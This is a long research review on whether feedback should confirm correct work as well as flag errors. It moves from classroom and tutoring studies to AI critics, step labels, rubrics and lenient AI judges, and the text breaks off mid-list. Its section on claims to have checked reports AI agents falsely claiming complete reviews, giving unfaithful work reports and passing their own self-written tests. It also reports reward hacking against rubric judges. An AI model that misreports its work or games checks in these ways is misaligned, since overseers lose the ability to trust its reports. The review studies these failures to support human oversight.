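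The reanalysis adds little to the figures on praise. Wisniewski and colleagues have no separate category for it, and they had to leave out Wilkinson's 1981 meta-analysis of teacher praise because its data were no longer available. Wilkinson found an average effect of 0.12, close to the 0.14 in Hattie's database and the 0.09 from Kluger and DeNisi. The three figures aren't independent, since Hattie's synthesis drew on earlier meta-analyses that probably included the other two.

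### Averaging unlike studies

Critics have long objected that an average for "feedback" combines things that have little in common. The 2007 figures cover teacher comments, cash payments, video recordings and university students' ratings of their professors. The education researcher Robert Slavin argued in *John Hattie Is Still ‘Wrong’* (2018), a letter to Education Week, that Hattie accepted meta-analyses without examining the studies in them.

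One of Slavin's examples was a 1988 meta-analysis by Rummel and Feinberg, which the 2007 review lists with an effect of 0.60. The meta-analysis covered short experiments on whether paying people for something they already enjoyed would make them do less of it later. Slavin pointed out that Rummel and Feinberg had scored a result as positive when people did do less of it, so the 0.60 was a harmful effect that the review counted as a benefit.

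The review lists 13 averages from earlier meta-analyses of feedback, and their simple mean is 0.53, not 0.79. Reversing the sign of the Rummel and Feinberg result lowers the mean to 0.44. The row for corrective feedback, the source of the 0.37, lists fewer effects (1,040) than studies (1,149), although a study normally has to supply at least one effect to be included in an average. These problems make small differences between rows hard to trust, but they don't show that feedback is ineffective.

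Wisniewski and colleagues found other problems in the wider set of meta-analyses that Hattie used. One meta-analysis of music as a reward reported an effect size of 11.98 for a mathematics experiment. Taken literally, this would place the average student in the rewarded group about twelve standard deviations above the average student in the comparison group. The original article on the experiment did not report the standard deviations needed to check the calculation.

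In his 2009 book *Visible Learning*, Hattie answered the charge of mixing apples and oranges by saying that anyone who studies fruit has to do so. In an Education Week (2018) column responding to Slavin, he also stressed the need to look for moderators, the conditions that make an effect larger or smaller, and to interpret effect sizes with care. His lawyers confirmed in a letter, which Retraction Watch published as *Letter to Ms Youmshajekian re Prof Hattie* (2025), that he still disagrees with his critics on method, and noted that he has replied to them in print.

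In their 2020 paper, Wisniewski and colleagues defend combining varied studies as a first step towards finding out what makes feedback work, but they concede part of the criticism, concluding that feedback "cannot be understood as a single consistent form of treatment". They attribute most of the fall from 0.79 to 0.48 to excluding studies that lacked usable data or did not measure learning in an educational setting. For 21 of 24 earlier meta-analyses, however, the new average agreed with the old one within the margin of error.

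The fruit argument is reasonable when the question is whether feedback usually helps. It is much less useful for choosing between two critique formats, because the studies of each may differ in many ways besides format. The criticism therefore weakens precise rankings more than it weakens the broad finding that uninformative approval does little. That finding has a plausible explanation and does not depend on the 0.79 figure or any one disputed meta-analysis.

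### What kind of mark the model supports

The model's practical advice is to give specific information about the task, preferably with something the learner can use next time, and to leave out approval of the person. Applied to line 5 of the grading function, this separates marks that may look alike:

| Mark beside line 5 | What the student learns |
|---|---|
| "Great work!" | That the reader approves |
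| "Correct" | That this line needs no change |
| "Correct: sorts a new list, so the original keeps its order" | That the line needs no change, and why |

The first mark is praise, and the evidence gives little reason to add it. The second is confirmation. It is informative, but a student who was already sure of the line gains little from it, and a student who got it right by luck may not find out why it works. The third is the kind of positive annotation that Hattie and Timperley's model supports, because the reason it gives also applies to the next program in which sorting could disturb someone else's data.

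Even the third kind of mark is useful only if it is true. Hattie and Timperley cite research in which undeserved success feedback left people less certain about their performance and more likely to handicap themselves, for example by creating excuses for failure in advance. A critic that marks lines correct without checking them would give such feedback. The student would also have less reason to look for the defect, so a false confirmation could do more harm than leaving the line unmarked.

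This research therefore supports positive annotations only indirectly. It found that informative feedback generally works better, and an annotation that gives reasons is informative. None of the averages isolates the effect of adding confirmation to correction. To measure that effect, researchers have to give two groups the same corrections and confirm correct steps for only one of them, as they did with SQL-Tutor, a program that teaches students to write database queries.

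## Experiments that add confirmation of correct steps to error feedback

The standard version of SQL-Tutor comments only on the errors in students' database queries. *The effect of positive feedback in a constraint-based intelligent tutoring system* (Mitrovic, Ohlsson and Barrow, 2013) compared it with a version that also confirmed some of what students got right. This experiment comes closest to comparing the grading function's two records, although its readers were learning from comments on their own work.

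### Right but unsure

The researchers hypothesize that confirmation works by reducing uncertainty. A student may get a step right while half guessing, perhaps by copying a pattern from an earlier problem. An error message can't help with that step, because the step contains no error. Without confirmation, the student may do something else next time. In *Data Driven Automatic Feedback Generation in the iList Intelligent Tutoring System*, Fossati, Di Eugenio, Ohlsson and colleagues (2015) suggest two ways in which confirmation could teach. The student might form a new rule about when to take the step, or trust an existing rule more. If so, confirming a step that the student was already sure of should achieve little.

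To apply the hypothesis, a program has to work out which correct steps the student was unsure about. SQL-Tutor represents its subject as a set of constraints, which are rules with two parts. One part states when the rule applies, and the other states what must then be true (Fossati, 2008, *The role of positive feedback in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*). For example, a rule might apply whenever a query uses two tables and require the query to state how their rows match. The standard version of SQL-Tutor responds when a student breaks a rule.

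A query can satisfy many rules, so confirming all of them would produce a long list of things the student already knew. The program also can't directly observe how confident a student is, so Mitrovic and colleagues used the student's history with each rule to decide when to confirm it. For instance, a student who satisfies a rule after breaking it earlier is more likely to be unsure of it than one who has satisfied it ten times in a row.

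Besides confirming that the step is correct, the message states which features of the problem made the step right, what it is in conceptual terms, and what it changed. This makes the message close to a positive annotation with a reason. For the two-table rule, it might read: "Grades and names are in different tables, so the query needs a join condition. You matched them on student number, so each grade now appears beside the right name."

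### The same learning in half the time

| | Errors only | Errors and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 18 |
| Rules learned | About the same | About the same |
| Time on the system | 194 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Time per solved problem | 9.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Exam scores | No difference | No difference |

Mitrovic and colleagues conclude that students who received confirmation learned twice as fast. That matches the total times, but measured by time per solved problem, these students were only about 1.7 times as fast. Either would be a large effect for a few extra messages. Confirmation made students faster, but neither the number of rules learned nor the exam scores showed that it left them knowing more.

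The times are also less reliable than they appear. Students decided how long to use the program, and times in the errors-only group varied widely. If one of those 23 students had left the program open for an extra ten hours, the group's average would have risen by 26 minutes, a quarter of the gap. If the standard deviation was as large as the average, the standard error of that average would be about 40 minutes. With groups this small, the true advantage could be much smaller than a factor of two.

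It is also unclear which part of the messages helped. A student who trusts SQL-Tutor to catch errors can already infer that a part of the query without an error message is right, so the confirmation may have added little information about correctness, and most of the benefit may have come from the explanation. Testing this would require a third group that received the same explanations at the same moments without being told that anything was right. If the benefit came from the explanations, the result supports annotations with reasons more than it supports ticks alone.

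### The nearest follow-up

A 2008 conference paper by Barrow and colleagues reports the same pattern with SQL-Tutor, but it appears to be an earlier account of the same study, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

The nearest follow-up by another team is iList, a program that teaches linked lists, a basic way of storing data in which each item points to the next. Fossati and colleagues observe that most tutoring programs give mainly negative feedback because an error is easier to recognise than the right moment for a confirmation. Their solution was to learn from the records of earlier students. From those records, iList estimates the chance that a student in a given position will go on to solve the problem. It then applies two rules:

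- If the student reaches a position with an estimated chance of zero, the program sends a negative message.
- If a move improves the student's chances and the student seemed unsure, the program sends a positive one.

The program treats students as unsure if their time at a given point is more than one standard deviation above the average for earlier students, adjusted for the student's usual pace. It also treats them as unsure if they had previously undone, redone or restarted their work there. A positive message starts with something like "good move!" and then describes what the move did to the list.

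More than 200 students used one of five versions of iList. Students learned somewhat more with the more sophisticated versions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to confirmation, because the version that added positive messages about moves also added negative ones. iList shows that a program can select uncertain correct steps automatically, but these results don't show whether confirming them helps.

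Students may not read the messages closely either. In a trial of an early iList that gave only negative feedback, 33 students said they read its messages, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. But Fossati found from the program's logs that they kept each message open for about three and a half seconds, which implies a reading speed of 532 words a minute, compared with about 200 for people reading to learn.

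### Counting messages in 54 tutoring sessions

Mitrovic and colleagues also drew on evidence from 54 recorded sessions with human tutors, in which positive messages predicted how much students learned and negative messages did not. Fossati published an early analysis of these sessions. Each student had one session on linked lists and other data structures, with either an experienced professor or an undergraduate tutor, and took a test before and after it. The tutors gave about eight positive messages for every negative one.

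Fossati used multiple regression to estimate how first test score, session length and the numbers of positive and negative messages each related to learning when the other factors stayed the same. In the table, a coefficient of 0.30 for positive messages means that a student one standard deviation above average in positive messages gained 0.30 standard deviations more than otherwise expected.

| Topic | Positive messages | Negative messages |
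|---|---|---|
| Linked lists | 0.46 (borderline) | −0.53 |
| Stacks | 0.61 | −0.55 |
| Binary search trees | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| All topics | 0.30 | −0.23 (borderline) |

These results are more mixed than the later summary. On two of the three topics, students who received more negative messages learned significantly less, and on the third, neither kind of message predicted learning. Across all topics, the model explained 29% of the variation in learning without the two message counts and only 32% with them.

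A correlation like this is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because the student's performance partly determines which messages the tutor gives. A student who learns quickly takes more correct steps for the tutor to confirm and makes fewer mistakes. Positive messages would then go with large gains and negative messages with small ones even if neither had any effect. Taking the first test score into account doesn't solve this, since two students who start with the same knowledge can learn at different speeds. In the SQL-Tutor experiment, by contrast, the version of the program determined whether students could receive confirmation.

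### Correct answers that felt like guesses

Memory researchers have tested the role of uncertainty more directly, by asking people how sure they are. In *Correcting a Metacognitive Error* (Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, 2008), 30 students took a general-knowledge quiz with four options per question. They had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence. For half of the questions, they then saw the question again with the right answer for four seconds. For the other half, they saw only an instruction to wait. Five minutes later, they took a second test without answer options.

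On the second test, students reproduced 85% of the correct answers they had called guesses if they had seen the feedback, and 40% if they had not. Feedback helped less as confidence rose, and it did not reliably help with high-confidence answers, which students nearly always remembered anyway. The uncertainty-reduction hypothesis predicts this pattern.

Correcting errors still mattered far more than confirming right answers. When students first answered a question wrong, they got it right on the second test 82% of the time with feedback and 3% without it. For questions they first answered right, the figures were 93% and 79%. Students answered a little over half of the questions correctly at first, so feedback on right answers added about 7 percentage points to the final score and feedback on wrong answers added about 37.

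A second experiment, with another 30 students and a two-day delay, measured calibration. On questions with earlier feedback, students were on average 83% confident on the final test and got 82% right. On questions without feedback, they were 56% confident and got 47% right. Feedback also made them better at telling which of their final answers were right, which is the most relevant result for supervisors because they need to know when to trust their own judgment. But students received feedback on both right and wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from confirming the right ones.

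The feedback also repeated the answer, so it did more than confirm it. The four extra seconds of study might have helped students remember a lucky guess even if they paid no attention to whether it was right.

### Why other studies found no benefit

Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that feedback on correct answers makes little difference. In one of the larger studies, *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?* (2005), Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues taught 258 people the English meanings of 20 Luganda words. The participants took two tests in the first session and a final test a week later. Showing the right answer after an error raised later recall by 494%. After a correct response, it made no significant difference whether people saw the answer, the word "correct" or nothing.

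Butler and colleagues think the difference comes from whether people had to answer. Participants in the Luganda study could choose "I can't even guess", and people who can skip a question tend to withhold answers they doubt. Most of the correct answers they do give are therefore ones they were already fairly sure of, so confirming them adds little.

This explanation probably accounts for much of the conflict, but not all of it. Pashler and colleagues reported separately on correct answers that participants in the Luganda study gave with very low confidence. A week later, people recalled 23% of these if they had seen the right answer, 22% if they had seen "correct", 29% after a blank five-second pause and 4% if the program had moved straight on. These percentages are based on few answers, and most have standard errors of 12 to 17 points, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The answers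 may also have differed in kind, because someone who types the right translation of an unfamiliar word must have remembered something, whereas anyone can pick the right option out of four by luck. Confirmation may be most useful when the learner had little reason for the answer.

Pashler and colleagues recommend that teaching programs explain errors and move straight on after correct answers, because learners can infer from the lack of comment that they were right. This reasoning supports critique-only feedback if the program catches every error, as a language tutor with an answer key can. But when a critic misses many defects, the reader can't safely assume that whatever drew no comment is correct, so accurate confirmation has more to add.

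### Learning from success and failure

People may learn less from negative feedback than from positive feedback, even when the negative feedback contains all the information they need. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, tested this in five studies with 1,674 participants. In one task, people guessed which of two symbols in an invented script represented an animal. The researchers told some participants that all their answers were correct and others that all were incorrect. Since there were only two options, "incorrect" identified the right answer as surely as "correct" did. On a later test that asked about the same symbols in reverse, people who had heard "incorrect" did worse.

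Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem. In support of this, participants who had failed remembered fewer of their own answers, and people learned as much from someone else's failure as from someone else's success.

In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) repeated the symbol task in two preregistered experiments with 520 people. The first experiment varied whether people would earn money for right answers on the final test or lose it for wrong ones, although the payments were identical. The second varied whether people also saw the right answer after each guess. Random guessing would score 50%.

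| Condition | Final score after "incorrect" | Final score after "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money for right answers (as in the original) | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Lose money for wrong answers | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Right answer not shown (as in the original) | 61.6% | 86.2% |
| Right answer shown | 74.8% | 84.9% |

The original effect replicated clearly. It was much smaller when people stood to lose money, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. It also shrank when people saw the right answer, though a ten-point gap remained. This second result is less certain because the change in the gap was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences in personality and attitude (p = 0.084 before, 0.033 after). Part of the disadvantage of "incorrect" may be that working out the other answer takes an extra step.

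#### A problem with the scoring

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* objects that the symbol task may not measure learning properly. Suppose someone guesses that the left-hand symbol is the animal, learns nothing from the feedback, and later answers consistently with that guess. The task counts the later answer as right if the feedback was "correct" and wrong if it was "incorrect", so two people who learned nothing could get opposite scores.

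This could produce the whole effect. Suppose people in both groups learned 40% of the answers, and on the rest stuck with their first guess four times out of five. Those told "correct" would score 40% + 48% = 88%, and those told "incorrect" would score 40% + 12% = 52%. These nearly match the scores in the first row of the table, even though both groups in this example learned the same amount. The scores therefore can't rule out this explanation, though the calculation doesn't prove it. The commentary also reports an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving people any feedback during the task.

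*Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”* accepts that consistency can explain the result in some versions of the task but denies that it explains the original. It argues that this explanation would require people to believe they should stick with their first intuition after learning something new. The finding about other people's failures doesn't obviously settle the dispute, because someone who watches another person guess has no first answer of their own to stick with.

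A little teaching seems to remove the effect, whatever its cause. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people. The disadvantage of failure persisted when the feedback referred to "the answer" instead of "your answer", and when people expected the task to be hard. It disappeared when the task followed a rule and people received brief instruction on the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed then learned new material better than people who had succeeded.

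This suggests that a flag should come with an explanation. It doesn't show that the explanation also needs confirmation alongside it, because these experiments compared positive feedback with negative feedback and gave nobody both.

### Training people to supervise AI systems

None of these experiments trained people to judge AI outputs, so what follows is a considerable extrapolation. The memory experiments also tested people on questions they had already seen, while a supervisor has to judge new outputs.

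Suppose a company trains supervisors on a mix of programs with known defects and programs that experts have verified as correct, so the trainer can tell them whether each judgment was right. If the trainer comments only on mistakes, a supervisor who correctly accepted line 5 of the grading function, but wasn't sure that line 2 had made a new list, might flag a similar line next time. Confirming the judgment and explaining why it was right could prevent that false flag. It could also improve the supervisor's calibration, as feedback did for the students in the second quiz experiment.

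The trainer would need to ask the supervisor for a confidence rating and a reason before revealing the answer. Confidence ratings would show which correct judgments are most worth confirming, so trainers could spend most of their time on mistakes, where the quiz experiment found larger gains. The reason matters because a supervisor can reject a defective program over an imaginary bug. If the trainer just said "correct", the supervisor might learn to look for that bug again.

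Discouragement is a more plausible problem in this kind of training than in everyday oversight, because the comments in training are about the supervisor's own mistakes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found that people learned well from other people's failures.

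## Marking what is correct in AI outputs: methods, evidence and failures

SQL-Tutor can safely confirm a step because its rules determine whether the step is right. A critic reviewing an AI output rarely has such rules, so some of its confirmations will be false, and the supervisor needs to know how much to trust them.

### What a confirmation is worth

A critic that can use positive annotations leaves each part of an output flagged, confirmed or blank. Let *a* be the share of correct parts that it confirms and *b* the share of wrong parts that it confirms. For a confirmed part,

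odds of being wrong = odds before × *b* / *a*.

A confirmation divides the odds of an error by the ratio *a*/*b*, so a ratio of 15 cuts them to a fifteenth. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change and the confirmation gives the supervisor no information.

If the critic writes "correct" wherever it found no defect, it confirms a share 1 − *f* of the correct parts and 1 − *h* of the wrong ones. This formula then becomes the formula for silence, so the mark adds no information beyond what a blank already gives. A confirmation adds information only if it reports a separate check, such as a test that the critic ran on that line.

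In an example with invented numbers, a program has 1,000 lines, of which 100 are wrong. The critic reads them all and flags 60 of the wrong lines and 45 correct ones. It could then leave the other 895 lines unmarked, mark them all "correct", or run tests and confirm only the lines that the tests support. Suppose it runs the tests and confirms 540 correct lines and 4 wrong ones, leaving the other unflagged lines blank because no test reached them.

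| What the critic does | Flagged lines | Confirmed lines | Blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags defects only | 105 (57% wrong) | | 895 (4.5% wrong) |
| Writes "correct" beside everything else | 105 (57% wrong) | 895 (4.5% wrong) | |
| Confirms what its tests support | 105 (57% wrong) | 544 (0.7% wrong) | 351 (10.3% wrong) |

The critic misses the same 40 errors in all three cases. But with the tests, 36 of them are in the 351 unmarked lines, so a supervisor with little time knows where to look. An unmarked line is now about as likely to be wrong as a line nobody has reviewed, so a supervisor who still treats it as probably fine will trust it too much.

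### Step labels

The oldest large collection of such marks for language models comes from *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step of a solution instead of only on the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea.

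The researchers collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict them. To score a solution, they multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. When they picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, it was right on 78% of the test problems.

Lightman and colleagues compared step labels with labels on final answers but did not try a version with negative labels alone. That version would have held almost the same information, because their labelers worked through each solution in order and stopped at the first error, partly to keep costs down. If the first error is at step 6, a reader who knows this rule can infer that the labeler passed steps 1 to 5 and never judged step 7. Using negative labels alone would lose only the distinction between positive and neutral. A defect-only record is therefore easy to interpret when the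 reader knows exactly what the reviewer examined.

Later methods automate the labelling, and their marks mean different things. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels steps as good, OK or bad. Its labelling instructions count a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify, so the label covers both wrong steps and steps that are merely hard to check. In *PRISM* (2026), a model marks each step +1, 0 or −1, and the system uses the scores to choose which solutions to keep, revise and vote for. By default, the same model writes and marks the solutions. The method includes a procedure for cases where solutions with different answers get similarly high scores. At least one of those solutions must be wrong, so high scores alone don't show that a solution is correct.

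*LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step correct if Lean accepts that version. The label then depends on more than a model's opinion, provided the translation is faithful. The check can also reject correct steps. In one example, the mathematics was right, but the step got a negative label because the translation named a theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept.

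### Scoring rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging an answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, has a separate physician-written rubric for each conversation. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether the answer met it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Experts or language models can apply the criteria. An answer meets a positive criterion by including something it should, and a negative one by committing a particular fault.

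*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A conversation's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available. If a rubric has criteria worth 8, 6, 6 and −10, an answer that earns the 8 and one of the 6s but commits the fault worth −10 scores (8 + 6 − 10) / 20, or 20%, while an empty answer scores 0%.

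Other rubrics give credit for each fault the answer avoids. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), for instance, records a 1 when the judge finds that a pitfall is absent. Under this kind of scoring rule, the answer with the fault would get 14 of 30 points (47%) and the empty answer 10 of 30 (33%). Both scores are higher, but the added credit only relabels the absence of a criticism. For a given question, the rule adds the same 10 points to every answer and divides by the same larger total, so it ranks the answers as before.

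Rubrics can also have the opposite imbalance from a list of defects, giving more weight to what an answer should contain than to its errors. The instructions for writing criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give an essential point a weight of 5 and a pitfall only −1 or −2. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria from a different collection. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On HealthBench the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

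They then trained a small language model on medical questions, using a fairly reliable AI judge and rubrics from the same collection. Three stronger judges compared its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

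A record made up mostly of credits can therefore mislead too. The evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the criteria or train on penalties alone. As next steps, they suggest reweighting the criteria and adding more negative ones.

### Liked and disliked passages

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and ticked reasons for each. They marked 1,303 passages as disliked (about 4.7 per answer) and only 145 as liked (about 0.5 per answer). The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

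A like here records approval and doesn't mean that anyone checked the facts. An unmarked passage means little, because nobody asked the annotators to mark every good or bad one. When several people marked the same answers, they rarely chose the same passages. *Text2Grad* (2025) has a similar problem with unmarked text. It uses GPT-4o to write a critique of a summary and pick out up to two good and two poor phrases, so a phrase may go unmarked only because GPT-4o had already picked two others.

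In human comparisons, answers from the model trained on the rewrites did better than those from a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers (Elo ratings of 1634 and 1465). This is little evidence of whether marking liked passages helped, since the training pairs came only from rewriting disliked ones. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether annotators could have skipped marking the likes.

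### Judges that approve too readily

The value of all these marks depends on how often the judge approves wrong work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models whether comments on faulty student programs were valid. They had human labels for comments by six of the models, and about 7.5% of those comments were invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this an "agreeableness bias", though the study doesn't test whether the judges approve in order to please anyone.

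*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in harder material. Mathematical experts labelled 1,860 steps in three leading models' solutions to olympiad-level problems, and 42% of the steps were wrong. The weaker AI judges marked nearly every step as correct.

| Judge and task | Correct parts confirmed | Wrong parts confirmed | Worth of a confirmation | Chance of error, before and after |
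|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, comments on code | Over 96% | Over 75% | At most 1.3 | 7.5% → about 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, comments on code | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.8 | 7.5% → 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1, proof steps | 98% | 86% | 1.1 | 42% → 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, proof steps | 97% | 56% | 1.7 | 42% → 29% |
| GPT-5, proof steps | 94% | 21% | 4.4 | 42% → 14% |

The rates for proof steps are derived from two published averages and assume that each judge did better on correct steps than on wrong ones. That assumption fits the description of the weaker judges but is less certain for GPT-5. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But the value of a confirmation varied so much between judges that a supervisor can't assume what it would be for a new judge.

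Training against a lenient judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubric credits their model newly earned at each stage of training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the false credits, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In another third, the judge credited something the answer never stated. Confirming one specific claim at a time and quoting the passage that supports it should make both mistakes harder to make.

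#### Adding judges and correcting the totals

One way to counter lenient judges is to combine several. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. When any four judges could together veto a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of valid ones. Valid comments were then about 1.4 times as likely to pass as invalid ones, a lower ratio than Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved alone.

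Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 judge. By the standard formula for correlated observations, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones.

Another reply is to measure a judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled and then correct its scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. A judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones would approve 85.5% of a set in which half the answers are wrong. Anyone who knows the two rates can calculate from that figure that only half the answers are correct. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues used a similar correction to estimate each model's share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points. The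 method corrects the total but can't identify which approvals are false. For a supervisor reading a single review, the measured rates are more useful as a warning that an approval is weak evidence of correctness.

A three-way record has one advantage over these judges, which have to accept or reject everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro's approvals were more reliable partly because it approved less often, but that strictness also led it to reject 16% of valid comments. A critic that can leave doubtful parts blank can be strict about confirming without raising more false flags.

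### Claims to have checked

A confirmation that reports a separate check is useful only if the check took place. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents' reports of their reviews matched what they had done. The agents had to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs, in which the researchers had hidden defects. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and used the logs to see what each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

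By that lenient standard, 67.9% of 1,140 reviews left out at least one file. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% contained a false claim of completeness, 27.5% did not disclose the gap and 19.6% disclosed it. There were 409 false claims of completeness and only 366 complete reviews, so even if every complete review had included such a claim, more than half of the claims would have been false.

Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that covered every file. The five scenarios were deliberately demanding, so these rates shouldn't be applied to routine work.

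False claims also occur in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The problem emerged only when the user ran the code and saw the same errors as before.

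Reports that admit failure or partial completion are much more trustworthy than reports that claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine unsupported reports in its main tests, all of which claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the logs. Most of the unsupported reports on newly built agents claimed success for code that had never been run in its final form.

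Even a true claim that tests passed can be too reassuring. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined failed coding tasks in which the agent's last test run had passed and the agent had then claimed success. In about half of them, that run used the project's own test suite, and in the rest it used a script the agent had written or a narrower test. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. A report that tests passed is therefore incomplete unless it includes which tests ran, who wrote them and which version of the code they ran on.

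The best way to handle a critic's false claims about its work is to rely on logs instead of its own account. Software can record which files the critic opened and which tests it ran. Where a claim needs interpretation, another model can compare it with the logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than a model that was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

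### When a confirmation replaces the supervisor's own check

No published experiment appears to have measured whether positive marks on parts of an AI output make supervisors stop checking those parts. Yang and colleagues warn that false assurance may lead people to accept incomplete work, but they don't test this. The closest evidence comes from human studies of two-sided assistance and fact-checking displays, where a wrong verdict usually made people less accurate.

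Some supervisors are models, and these can be very deferential. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models critiques that asserted an answer and explained it. On one set of ranking questions, GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time on its own, 100% with truthful critiques, and 26% with critiques written to support a wrong answer. The misleading critiques were deliberate and covered the whole answer, so the figures show that this can happen but not how often it will.

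Checking less is sometimes reasonable. In the invented program, a supervisor would have to recheck an average of 136 confirmed lines to find one error, but only about 10 blank ones. Rechecking a confirmed line is therefore worthwhile only if missing an error is more than 136 times as bad as doing an unnecessary check. That probably isn't true for the grading function, but it may be for software that controls a medical device. A supervisor might wrongly apply this reasoning to a critic whose confirmations are worth 1.3 instead of 15. Organisations could guard against that by planting known errors among the confirmed parts and recording how many their supervisors catch.

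### The cost of marking everything

Verifying every part of an output takes a lot of time. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work for their 1,860 proof steps, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took only 9% longer to give a full set of likes, dislikes and reasons than to make an ordinary choice between two answers. But they were recording reactions to text they had to read anyway, and did not have to verify it.

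Most of the money spent on confirming every part of an output would go to parts that nobody doubted. Suppose a correct part is 15 times as likely to be confirmed as a wrong one. Confirmation would then lower a 1% chance of error to 0.07%, a drop of less than one percentage point, but it would lower a 30% chance to 2.8%, a drop of 27 points.

### A proposed format

These results suggest a record that follows three rules. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

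- **Confirm selectively.** The critic confirms parts that the supervisor has reason to doubt, much as SQL-Tutor confirmed steps that students were probably unsure of. Candidates include parts that the supervisor has asked about, parts that only some runs of the critic flag, and parts where an error would be costly.
- **State the check.** Each confirmation covers one claim and names the test or argument behind it. If the critic has only read the part and found nothing wrong, it leaves the part blank.
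- **Mark what was not examined.** Software adds these marks from the logs. A blank then has a single meaning, which is that the critic read the part and reported no defect.

For the grading function, the record might look like this:

| Part | Mark |
|---|---|
| Line 2 | Confirmed: given 0, `None` and 50, it kept the 0 and removed the `None` |
| Lines 3–4 | |
| Line 5 | Confirmed: after a test run, the teacher's own list was still in its original order |
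| Line 6 | Defect: drops the highest score |
| Line 7 | Defect: divides by the number of all tests |
| Rounding in line 7 | Not examined: averages that fall exactly halfway, such as 84.25 |

The record should come with the critic's error rates, measured on work that people have already checked. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately for each line of a checklist. These rates could also be reported separately for each kind of confirmation, because a mark backed by a test run may be far more reliable than one backed by an argument.

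#### How to test it on supervisors

An experiment would need programs in which experts have established which lines are right, with about half of the programs free of defects. A real critic would review them once, so that its missed defects, false flags and false confirmations occur at natural rates. Supervisors would then judge the programs with the same flags but one of four records, assigned at random:

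- the flags alone
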